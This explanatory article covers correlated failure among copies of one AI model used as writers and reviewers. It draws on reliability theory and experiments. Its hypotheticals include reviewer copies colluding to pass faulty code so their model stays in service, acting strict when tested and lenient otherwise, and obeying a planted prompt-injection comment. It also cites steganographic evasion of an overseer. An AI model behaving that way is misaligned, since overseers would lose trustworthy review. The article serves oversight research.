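# Correlated failure among copies of one AI model, without collusion

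## Copies, delegation and what separates shared failure from collusion

Correlated failure among copies of one AI model occurs when several running instances of the same model get the same cases wrong and therefore overlook one another's mistakes. This matters because an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools such as a file editor or a mail account, can delegate parts of its work to other instances of the same model and ask yet another instance to check the results. This looks like one employee reviewing another's draft, but how useful the review is depends on how alike the two instances are and why the first one went wrong.

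Safety researchers also worry that the instances in such arrangements might collude, with the reviewer seeing a fault and letting it through on purpose. An outside observer may be unable to tell collusion from shared failure, since the reviewer approves bad work in both cases. But the two have different causes, and different measures would stop them.

### What two copies share

A language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. To produce text, software applies the weights to a context, which is all of the model's input, including instructions, conversation, files and tool output. This gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. An instance is one such run with its own context,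 and two instances with the same weights are copies.

Copies therefore share whatever training put into the weights, including knowledge, habits, false beliefs and weaknesses. A model's "beliefs" here are only what it will reliably assert and act on. Copies may have different instructions, conversations or tools, and each has its own random draws when generating text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, lists these draws among the reasons an agent may act differently under identical conditions. One set of weights on one rack of processors can serve many conversations at once, so it can be unclear what counts as a single copy. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity that belongs to one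 conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. "Copy" has roughly that sense here.

A second copy is more likely to repeat an error that comes from the model's weights than one that comes from random sampling. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed used in sampling. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on another. A second copy has a fair chance of contradicting the wrong answer. The paper distinguishes these errors from those of a model that is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. Other copies of that model will repeat the mistake. The paper also treats models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward as a separate category. A reader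 who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell which of these mechanisms produced it.

When one instance delegates a task to another, the first is called the parent agent and the second the sub-agent. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude-based programming agent, defines a sub-agent as an isolated instance with its own context window that returns only its result. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, a sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation. The parent passes down only the text of the task and gets back only the sub-agent's final message, which it may condense. Developers can give a sub-agent its own instructions and fewer tools; one example in the documentation pairs a test runner with a code reviewer that can read files but not change them. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents.

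A "fork" is a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, so it shares the parent's context as well as its weights. A sub-agent need not be a copy of the parent, however, because the developer can assign the job to a different model, such as a more capable one when the review has to be strict.

### One billing program, two copies

Suppose an insurer asks an agent for a program that charges policyholders by the day, and some of the policies go back to the 1990s. The parent agent has one copy of its model write the program and another review it. Every copy applies the mistaken rule that a century year is never a leap year. Years divisible by 400 are an exception, so February 2000 had 29 days. The writer's program counts 365 days for 2000 and bills every old policy for one day too few. The reviewer checks the code line by line against the same mistaken rule, finds no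 fault and approves it. If the parent then has another copy write a test, that copy also uses the rule to calculate the expected bill, and the program passes.

Had each copy gone wrong on one calendar question in ten, and independently, both would have gone wrong on one question in a hundred. When the errors come from one belief in the weights, both go wrong on the same tenth. Correlated failure is the general term: two or more instances fail on the same cases more often than their separate failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. In symbols, for instances A and B,

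P(A and B both fail) > P(A fails) × P(B fails).

The definition concerns the pattern and leaves its cause open.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in systems where a generator writes code and a panel of reviewers judges it over several rounds. The arrangement cut the overall rate of security vulnerabilities by up to half, which is a reason not to dismiss it. But the generator kept introducing certain vulnerabilities while the reviewers grew overconfident, and once the panel had judged the code fit for deployment, it kept missing faults that the generator reintroduced in later rounds.

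### Three routes that need no intent

The billing program failed through a shared misconception, a false belief or wrong method that all copies have because they have the same weights. Reid and colleagues give the example of a bank-fraud system with five agents, all fine-tuned variants (versions with some further training) of one base model. When fraudsters find wording that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Their agreement mostly reflects their common origin, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges would be. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the argument to software security as a whole. If one model builds a program, defends it and attacks it to find holes, the stages are likely to fail in the same places, which weakens the protection that several stages provide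 when they fail in different places.

Copies can also fail together through prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose every copy has the right calendar, but an attacker has planted a comment in a file that both the writer and the reviewer must read. The comment tells any AI agent to keep the old date routine and leave it out of review reports, and both copies obey. Wording that works on one copy will probably work on another, since both process it with the same weights. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats an injection that works on every agent as a common shock, which affects all the agents at once, and distinguishes it from a compromise that spreads, where one agent's failure raises the chance of failure in others. The billing program would show the spreading kind if only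 the writer had read the planted comment and had then copied it into the code, where the reviewer came across it. In both cases the attacker intends harm, but neither copy is trying to help the other.

An error can also come from the task description. Suppose nobody has planted anything and the sub-agents can handle leap years correctly, but the parent's brief says "count 365 days for every year". One sub-agent takes this as the client's wish and implements it. The other checks the program against the brief and finds that they match. Neither can check the brief against the insurer's contract, because the parent passes down only the text of the task. Reid and colleagues describe a longer hypothetical chain of the same sort, in which a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500, a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, and a planning agent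 rearranges the factory around them.

An inherited error can occur without shared weights. A person, or a model from another company, would approve the same program if they saw only the same brief. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that mixing different models will not necessarily protect a system, because they can all rely on the same misleading context. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, conformity bias, in which agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors during a discussion. A reviewer who reads the writer's confident note about leap years before reading the code is also exposed to this bias.

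The routes combine easily because the parent is usually a copy too. It may hold the false belief about century years and put it into the brief. Replacing the reviewer with a better-informed one then helps only if the new reviewer disputes the brief.

### Collusion as a matter of cause

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that collusion has no universal definition. The word generally refers to secretive cooperation that harms a third party. Lawyers and economists call it explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. For AI systems, the survey counts any unwanted cooperation as collusion, partly because it is hard to ascribe intent to something as simple as a trading algorithm. Its example is the German petrol market, where pricing algorithms spread from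 2017 and margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, so motorists paid more whether or not the algorithms can be said to have intended it.

A narrower sense of collusion is more useful for judging what review by a copy is worth. In this sense, copies collude when they deliberately favour or shield one another in pursuit of a goal. The test is whether the reviewer would still approve if it knew the same things but wanted something different. The reviewer with the false calendar would approve the program even if it wanted only to expose the writer, so it is not colluding. In a different case, both copies know that February 2000 had 29 days. The insurer has announced that it will change suppliers if too many programs fail review, and the copies want their model to stay in service. The reviewer sees the missing day and approves the program anyway. This is collusion, because the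 reviewer would have rejected the program if it had not wanted the model to stay in service.

The counterfactual alone is not quite enough to establish collusion. A reviewer that passes everything to finish sooner would also become stricter under a different goal, but its leniency isn't collusion. To count as collusion, the leniency has to be intended to help the other instance or to serve a goal the instances share.

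Hammond and colleagues treat collusion and correlated failure separately. Collusion is one of their three failure modes, which they sort by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. They list "homogeneity and correlated failures" under the effects of networks, among risk factors that they describe as largely independent of incentives. They mention the two together in only one sentence, about safety, where they warn that agents with the same training might be able to collude or might fail non-independently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise lists collusion and cascading failure as different hazards. These hazards differ in their causes, but the observable patterns overlap, because colluding copies also fail on the same cases more often than independence would predict. The joint failures an observer counts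 could therefore result from collusion or from a shared misconception.

### Why silence between copies proves little

Reading the messages that the copies exchange may not distinguish collusion from shared failure, because in the altered story they need not exchange any. The writer can reason that the reviewer has the same weights, and therefore the same wish to stay in service, and will see that approval serves that wish. The reviewer can reason the same way about the writer. Each independently arrives at the policy of letting small faults in its own model's work pass.

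Philosophers and game theorists have long studied this kind of reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who faces a near-duplicate may cooperate because it expects the duplicate to make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues trace the idea to Douglas Hofstadter and others; Hofstadter called it superrationality. They add in a footnote that two decisions can become correlated only if information is transferred, but that the information can come from a common cause instead of a message. For copies, the training that produced their weights is such a cause.

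There is some evidence on whether language models can converge without talking. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Under one instruction the player simply picked an option, under another it guessed what a partner would choose, and under a third it tried to choose the same option as the partner. The measure of success is a coordination index,

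CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ the number who chose option j. It gives the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. Aharon and colleagues multiply it by the number of options, so that purely random choice scores 1 on average.

The main comparison used seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models beat the human players when the instruction was only to pick. Their lead narrowed when the instruction was to guess or to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions under those two instructions. Models from a single family matched one another far more often than a mixed group did, because their outputs vary less.

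Copies can probably converge without exchanging messages, so an empty message log does not rule out collusion. But the models' advantage over people was greatest when nobody had asked them to match, which makes convergence poor evidence of a plan. The models seemed weak at coordinating deliberately. Longer reasoning did not improve their scores, and GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then picked the first option in a shuffled list, which fails when the partner sees a different order. The seven models tested are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so this weakness may not last. The players also had no overseer to deceive. The experiment measures an ability that tacit collusion would require, but not whether copies are inclined to use it.

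Harmless-looking messages are also weak evidence against collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 hid information in ordinary text and got it past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

### Leniency towards one's own work

Some leniency fits neither description. Suppose the parent skips the second copy and asks the writer, in the same conversation, whether the program is right. The writer knows the calendar and would flag the missing day if somebody else presented the code, but here it lets the code pass. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) named this tendency in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A model rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own.

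The bias resembles collusion in that the verdict depends on whose work is under review, but like a shared misconception, it need not involve a goal. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely to have the same causes as collusion between scheming monitors (models that watch over other models while secretly pursuing their own ends), although the consequences are similar. They found that telling the model outright that it wrote the code makes little difference, whereas placing the code in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn makes a large one. This fits favouritism badly, because a reviewer that wanted to protect its own kind could be expected to act on the plain statement.

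Their remedy is to show the model the work in a new context. An ordinary sub-agent already starts with one, which doesn't include the conversation that produced the program. A fork's context does include that conversation, so by the same reasoning the fork should be susceptible to the bias.

| Case | What the reviewer believes | Does authorship matter? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misconception | That the program is right | No; it would pass the same fault in anyone's code | A test with expected bills from the real calendar, or a person or model that knows the rule |
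| Unintended leniency | That the program is acceptable, though in a new conversation it would find the fault | Yes, through the place of the work in the conversation; a statement of authorship does little | Fresh-session review: a copy that has not seen the writing of the program |
| Collusion | That the program is wrong | Yes, if the reviewer can tell or guess that a copy wrote it | A reviewer that does not share the goal, or a test outside the copies' control |

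Prompt injection and inherited errors do not depend on authorship either, but each needs its own remedy. The reviewer must not be exposed to the planted text, or must at least be resistant to it. It can catch an error in the parent's summary only if it also sees the insurer's contract.

Switching to a different model is also a less reliable way to correct a misconception than the table may suggest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several different models failed the same legal question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against measuring a system's diversity by its number of providers. The second model helps only if it lacks the false belief, and having a different developer is weak evidence that it does.

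### Why the cause matters when the result is the same

The insurer loses a day's premium in every case, but the right response depends on the cause. If it suspects collusion and forbids the copies to exchange messages, it won't correct a shared misconception. Sending every program to a fresh copy to avoid self-attribution bias won't correct it either, because the fresh copy learned the calendar from the same training. A test whose expected answers come from an actual calendar would have caught the missing day in all three rows of the table, provided that it included the year 2000.

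The cause of a reviewer's errors also determines how well a test predicts its later performance. A misconception about century years affects its review of any program that handles February 2000, regardless of who wrote the program or what is at stake. The insurer can therefore give the reviewer programs with known faults, count how many it approves, and expect roughly the same rate on similar programs in use. A colluding reviewer that suspects a test might be strict during the test and lenient when its model's future is at stake, so a clean result would be much less reassuring.

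Confusing shared failure with collusion can mislead in both directions. Hammond and colleagues write that schemes in which one AI system oversees another depend on the systems having different objectives, and that collusion immediately undermines such schemes. They can also fail without collusion, because a reviewer with a harmless objective will still approve a faulty program if it relies on the same wrong calendar as the copy that wrote it. Khullar and colleagues write that ruling out deliberate scheming does not rule out failures that look like collusion, and that finding such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming.

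Reid and colleagues judged in July 2025 that most of the risk then came from agents with too little ability rather than from strategic deception, and they advised readers to watch for a change as models improve. Their judgement is a reason for an organisation to suspect lack of ability first, but settling a particular case takes experiments that vary the reviewer's knowledge, the apparent author and the goal one at a time.

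## Theory: how much a second opinion is worth when errors are shared

An insurer can estimate two rates by testing its reviewer on a mix of programs known to be faulty and programs known to be correct. The conditional miss rate is the probability that the reviewer approves work, given that the work is wrong. The false rejection rate is the probability that it rejects work, given that the work is correct. How much an approval is worth depends on both rates and on the share of work that was wrong before review.

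### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong and that a reviewer passes 95% of the 900 correct ones, or 855. A lenient reviewer with a conditional miss rate of 80% also passes 80 of the wrong programs, so 80 of its 935 approvals, or 8.6%, are wrong. A strict reviewer with a conditional miss rate of 20% passes only 20 wrong programs, so 20 of its 875 approvals, or 2.3%, are wrong. The lenient reviewer's approval therefore lowers the chance that a program is wrong only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%.

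Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any set of rates. Let e be the share of work that is wrong before review, m the conditional miss rate and a the share of correct work that the reviewer passes. Then

P(wrong | approved) = e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)·a).

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and two reviewers each approve 95% of the correct ones. The lenient reviewer also approves 80% of the wrong answers, so the probability that an answer it approves is wrong is 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935, or 8.6%. The strict reviewer approves only 20% of the wrong answers, which lowers that probability to 0.020 / 0.875, or 2.3%.

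An approval multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by m/a. This ratio is 0.84 for the lenient reviewer and 0.21 for the strict one. A reviewer that rejected half of all programs at random would have a miss rate of 50%, compared with the lenient reviewer's 80%, but it would also pass only half of the correct programs. Its ratio would be 1, so its approval would leave the odds unchanged. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false rejection rate.

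The lenient reviewer rejects 45 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, so 31% of the programs it rejects are wrong, about three times the original error rate. A copy can therefore help find faults even when its approval gives little assurance that none remain.

A second reviewer's approval multiplies the odds of error by the same ratio again only if that reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. In that case, approval by two strict reviewers brings the chance of error down to 0.5%. If the second reviewer instead passes every wrong program that the first passed, its approval leaves the chance of error at about 2.3%. The value of the second approval therefore depends on the second reviewer's miss rate on wrong work that the first has passed, and for copies this may be much higher than the ordinary miss rate.

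### Why separate attempts fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams separately write programs for one specification and the system takes the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts help because they wear out at different times. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens when the programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

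They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for the specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of this population that fails on x. A project draws its programs at random from the population, and the inputs arrive at random with the frequencies they have in use. One program fails on a given x with probability θ(x), so its average failure probability over all inputs is E[θ]. Two programs drawn separately both fail on that x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

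P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean.

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs fail together would be E[θ]² alone. The variance term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So the programs should fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams never communicated. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with student programmers found that they did.

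Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, and therefore that the other landed tails too.

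Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time. In the example they both fail 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times as often, because two uncommon inputs cause most of the programs to fail.

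Failures can be correlated even when they are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a program fails on two inputs in ten thousand, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs in the population to fail. A majority vote needs seventeen programs to fail less than once in a billion inputs, but a designer who assumed independence would expect five to be enough.

For copies of a language model, the random draws made while generating text take the place of the choice of programmer. θ(x) is then the proportion of runs in which the model fails on x, where x must include everything in the context. If each copy makes its own draws and sees none of the others' output, the runs are independent for any given x. Human teams can only approximate this independence. It is lost when a reviewer reads the writer's reasoning, or when a copy later in a chain builds on an earlier copy's mistake.

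The theory is also easier to apply to copies of one model. Littlewood and colleagues considered θ(x) practically impossible to estimate for a new software project, since that would take many separately developed programs. A developer can run a language model on the same input fifty times at little cost. The proportion of pairs of runs in which both fail, averaged over a representative set of inputs, estimates E[θ²] directly. The estimate applies only to that mix of inputs. If the insurer bought another company's policies from the 1990s, hard dates would become more common and the estimate would no longer hold.

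### An example with two kinds of input

Suppose that 8% of inputs always defeat a model, perhaps because it has a false belief about them, and that the other 92% defeat it 2.17% of the time. One copy then fails with probability

0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.0217 = 0.10.

Two copies given the same input both fail with probability

0.08 × 1² + 0.92 × 0.0217² = 0.0804.

A majority vote of three copies fails when at least two of them fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on a given input. This probability is 1 on the hard inputs and about 0.0014 on the others, and it averages 0.0813 over all inputs. The table compares these results with those for copies that fail independently on 10% of inputs.

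| Event | If failures were independent | With the shared hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One copy fails | 10% | 10% |
| Two copies both fail | 1% | 8.0% |
| A majority of three fails | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| A majority of five fails | 0.9% | 8.0% |

When one copy has failed, the chance that another fails on the same input is 8.0/10, or 80%, instead of 10%, and this is the lenient reviewer's miss rate. If a copy reviews a program by working out the bills itself and approving the program when the results agree, its miss rate is 80% if copies that fail together always arrive at the same wrong bill, and lower if they sometimes arrive at different ones. Eckhardt and Lee's model counts both cases as joint failures, so it gives an upper limit for this kind of review. A reviewer that only reads the code may do better or worse, since finding a fault in a program is a different task from writing the program.

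### What repeated sampling removes

In the example, a single copy's random slips on the easier inputs cause errors in 2.0% of all work. A majority vote among three copies reduces this to 0.13%, and a vote among five reduces it to less than 0.01%. Voting does not reduce the errors on the 8% of inputs that the model always gets wrong, however many copies vote. In the earlier examples, voting can remove the error of a model that sometimes names the wrong mutation as a drug's target, provided that the model gives the right answer more often than not, but it cannot remove errors caused by the false rule about century years.

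Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of programs grows, the majority's failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which θ(x) is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. On any input where the model is wrong more often than right, extra votes make a wrong result more likely. In one of their examples, 60% of programs fail on a small set of inputs and none fail on the rest, and every added pair of programs makes the system less reliable. In another, seven programs are more reliable than any smaller or larger number. A vote is sure to help on average if no more than half of the population fails on any input, but an average failure rate below one half is not enough to guarantee this.

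These limits apply most directly to verdicts with two possible values, such as pass or reject. When there are many possible answers, a model can be wrong in 60% of its runs and a plurality vote will still pick the right answer, provided the errors are scattered enough that no single wrong answer reaches 40%. Systematic errors scatter least, because each copy applies the same mistaken rule and gets the same result.

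Consistency on its own is also poor evidence that an answer is correct. Developers can set a model to always pick the most probable token, so that copies given the same context produce nearly identical text. θ(x) is then close to 0 or 1 for every input. Two copies fail together about as often as one fails alone, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond a single answer.

A second copy can help more if its input is changed than if it is repeated. Littlewood and colleagues report that in fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines survived 82% of software failures. Many of the faults appeared only in a particular internal state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. In an experiment by Paul Ammann and John Knight, programs that had failed on an input were given a slightly altered version of it, and they failed again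 between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Rewording a task for a second copy may likewise avoid an error that one phrasing triggers, but a copy that uses the wrong calendar will use it however the question is phrased.

### When different methods help

The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula arises because both programs find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). The probability of joint failure becomes

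P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where the covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Copies given the same task cannot benefit from this. Their weights and context are the same, so θ_A and θ_B are the same function, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative. Their failures are independent at best, and only if all inputs are equally hard. To do better, the developer has to change which inputs are difficult for one of the copies. A copy that calculates dates with a tested calendar library will no longer fail on February 2000 because of its false belief. A copy with a new role in its instructions, such as "senior auditor", still has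 that belief, and its θ may hardly change.

A different method can help even when the covariance isn't negative. If two programs made by method A fail together as often as two made by method B, then one of each will fail together less often, unless A and B have the same chance of failing on every input. But if B is much less reliable than A, pairing them can be worse than using A twice. Suppose inputs come in two equally common kinds. Method A fails on 2% of the first kind and 1% of the second, while method B fails on 10% and 30%. B does worse on the kind that A handles better, yet A and B both fail 0.25% of the time, ten times as often as two programs made by method A. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for systems that take a majority vote of three programs, where using different methods can even make failure more likely.

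*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to reviewers. It replaces inputs with faults and lets θ_A(i) be the probability that review method A misses fault i. If two people apply method A separately, they both miss a randomly chosen fault with probability E[θ_A²], which is at least as high as it would be if their misses were independent. When the first review misses a fault, the fault is probably one that the method is bad at finding, so the second review is likely to miss it too.

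A test of the model used data from railway signalling. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test programs by running them. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers worked on two programs, each with eight planted faults. The average checker missed 42.6% of the faults and the average tester 48.3%, but the two groups tended to miss different ones. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 78% of checkers and 19% of testers missed another.

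From these figures Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two separate checks would leave 24.4% of the faults and two separate tests 30.6%. One check and one test would leave 18.9%, even though testing was the weaker method. That is also less than the 20.6% expected if the two were independent. In one of the two programs the difficulties had a slight positive correlation, but one check and one test still did better than two checks. With only sixteen faults, the exact percentages are unreliable. But the experiment shows that changing the method helped even though the reviewers came from the same student population, which is encouraging for anyone who has only one model but can give it different tools.

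### The effective number of reviewers

A common way to summarise dependence is to ask how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. The derivation in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts with n votes that each equal 1 with probability p and have the same correlation ρ with one another. The variance of their average is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent votes it would be p(1 − p)/n. The panel's average therefore varies as much as the average of

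n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. If ρ = 0.6, ten copies are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more copies barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, a ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves for panels of AI judges. With ρ = 0.6 the ceiling is 1.67, so a thousand copies are worth hardly more than ten.

Panels of different models can come close to such a ceiling too. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured the average correlation between pairs of judges in a pool of 13. On two datasets with human ratings it was 0.49, which would make even an unlimited panel worth only about 2.0 independent judges. On a third, whose reference ratings came from GPT-4, it was 0.71, which would lower the limit to 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families and found that they were worth about two independent judges.

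The formula requires every pair of reviewers to have the same correlation, or an average correlation that represents them adequately. It also requires similar error rates. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that otherwise the formula describes errors after rescaling them to a common variance. Copies with the same instructions and context meet both requirements better than a mixed panel does. In Eckhardt and Lee's model their correlation is

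ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ]·(1 − E[θ])),

which is about 0.78 in the example with two kinds of input. Ten such copies are worth about 1.2.

The correlation also has to be between errors. Two excellent reviewers will agree on almost everything because both approve good work and reject bad work, so a correlation between their verdicts would make them look redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports this problem in an experiment where each model judged the same answer repeatedly. When correct and incorrect answers were pooled, each model's repeated judgments seemed much more strongly correlated for two models that reason by default than for the others. The difference disappeared when the correlation was calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers.

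n_eff describes the variance of an average, but most panels take a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how joint failures vary between inputs, and a small calculation supports them. Both models in the table below fail on 10% of inputs overall and have ρ = 0.6, so by the formula ten copies of either are worth about 1.6 independent copies.

| Where the model fails | One copy | Majority of three | Limit with very many copies |
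|---|---|---|---|
| Always on 6.25% of inputs, and 4% of the time on the rest | 10% | 6.7% | 6.25% |
| 64% of the time on 15.6% of inputs, and never on the rest | 10% | 11.0% | 15.6% |

Voting helps the model that combines a few fixed errors with many random slips, but harms the model that is usually, though not always, wrong on a larger set of inputs. The effective number is therefore useful for showing that copies should not be counted as independent opinions, but it cannot replace measuring how often the panel's decision is wrong.

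### Shared errors and poor reviewing

A reviewer that misses 80% of a writer's errors may share the writer's false beliefs, or it may be bad at reviewing and miss 80% of any writer's errors, and the miss rate alone does not show which. A generally poor reviewer, unlike one that shares the writer's false beliefs, needs better instructions, more time or more ability, and a copy of a stronger model might be enough.

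The excess miss rate is meant to separate them. It is how much more often a reviewer misses its own model's errors than comparable errors made by others:

excess miss rate = P(passes | wrong, by its own model) − P(passes | wrong and comparable, by others).

A reviewer that passes 80% of its own model's errors and 30% of comparable errors by other models has an excess of 50 percentage points. If it passes 80% of its own model's errors and 78% of the other models' errors, the excess is 2 points, and the reviewer is weak at catching both. A large excess can come from a shared misconception, self-attribution bias or collusion, so the excess alone doesn't identify the cause.

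To be comparable, the two models' errors should come from the same tasks and be similar in kind and seriousness. Otherwise, one model may make obvious slips and the other subtle ones, and a reviewer will miss more of the subtle ones regardless of who wrote them. It also helps to give both sets to a reviewer from another model. If that reviewer also misses 80% of the first model's errors and 30% of the second's, the first model's errors are probably just harder to see.

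Errors can be correlated even when the excess is zero, because the comparison removes any blind spot that all the models share. If every model makes the same mistake about century years, a copy will miss that error as often in its own model's work as in other models' work. The ordinary conditional miss rate still includes these misses, so it is the figure to use in Bayes' theorem. The excess measures only the part of the problem that is specific to using the same model.

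Studies of joint failure need a similar correction, because weak programs share many failures by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected from their separate totals. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T if they fail independently. Two poor programs that each fail 20 of 30 tests should share about 13 failures by chance, so sharing 13 would not suggest dependence. Two good programs that each fail 3 of the 30 should share only 0.3 on average, so if they fail the same 3, the overlap is ten times what would be expected by chance.

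This calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so a few difficult tests can make any two programs look related. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing ordinary tests and extreme cases separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses other models to set its baseline. Each model answers every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the paper measures how often both models give the same wrong answer. It uses the remaining models to estimate how often this would happen anyway because a question is hard or one of its wrong options is especially attractive.

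Copies of one model can be a better choice than a mixed set, even when they share more errors, if the model is strong enough. Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes among programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Three programs from one model achieved 0.27 of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and five achieved 0.24, compared with 0.44 for mixed sets of either size. Yet the sets of three from one model passed every test 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the mixed sets. A copy can also be the better reviewer. For example, a copy that misses 40% of its own model's errors and 15% of other models' errors would still be a better check on its own model's work than an unrelated model that misses 60% of all errors, provided that both approve the same share of correct work.

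## Experiments on whether copies make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but only experiments can show how much more often. The earliest experiments used human programmers, and most recent ones compare different language models. Fewer researchers have run one model repeatedly on the same task, which a test of copies requires.

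### Twenty-seven programmers, one specification

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for an imagined anti-missile system from the same specification. The program read a set of radar points, checked them against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with one another. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets were separate so that no common test could remove the same fault from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

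Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about this experiment and its recent repetition. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, which counts against a shared teacher as the explanation. Experience did not protect against common faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other programs.

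About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not to the specification, so the faults are a human counterpart of the shared misconception.

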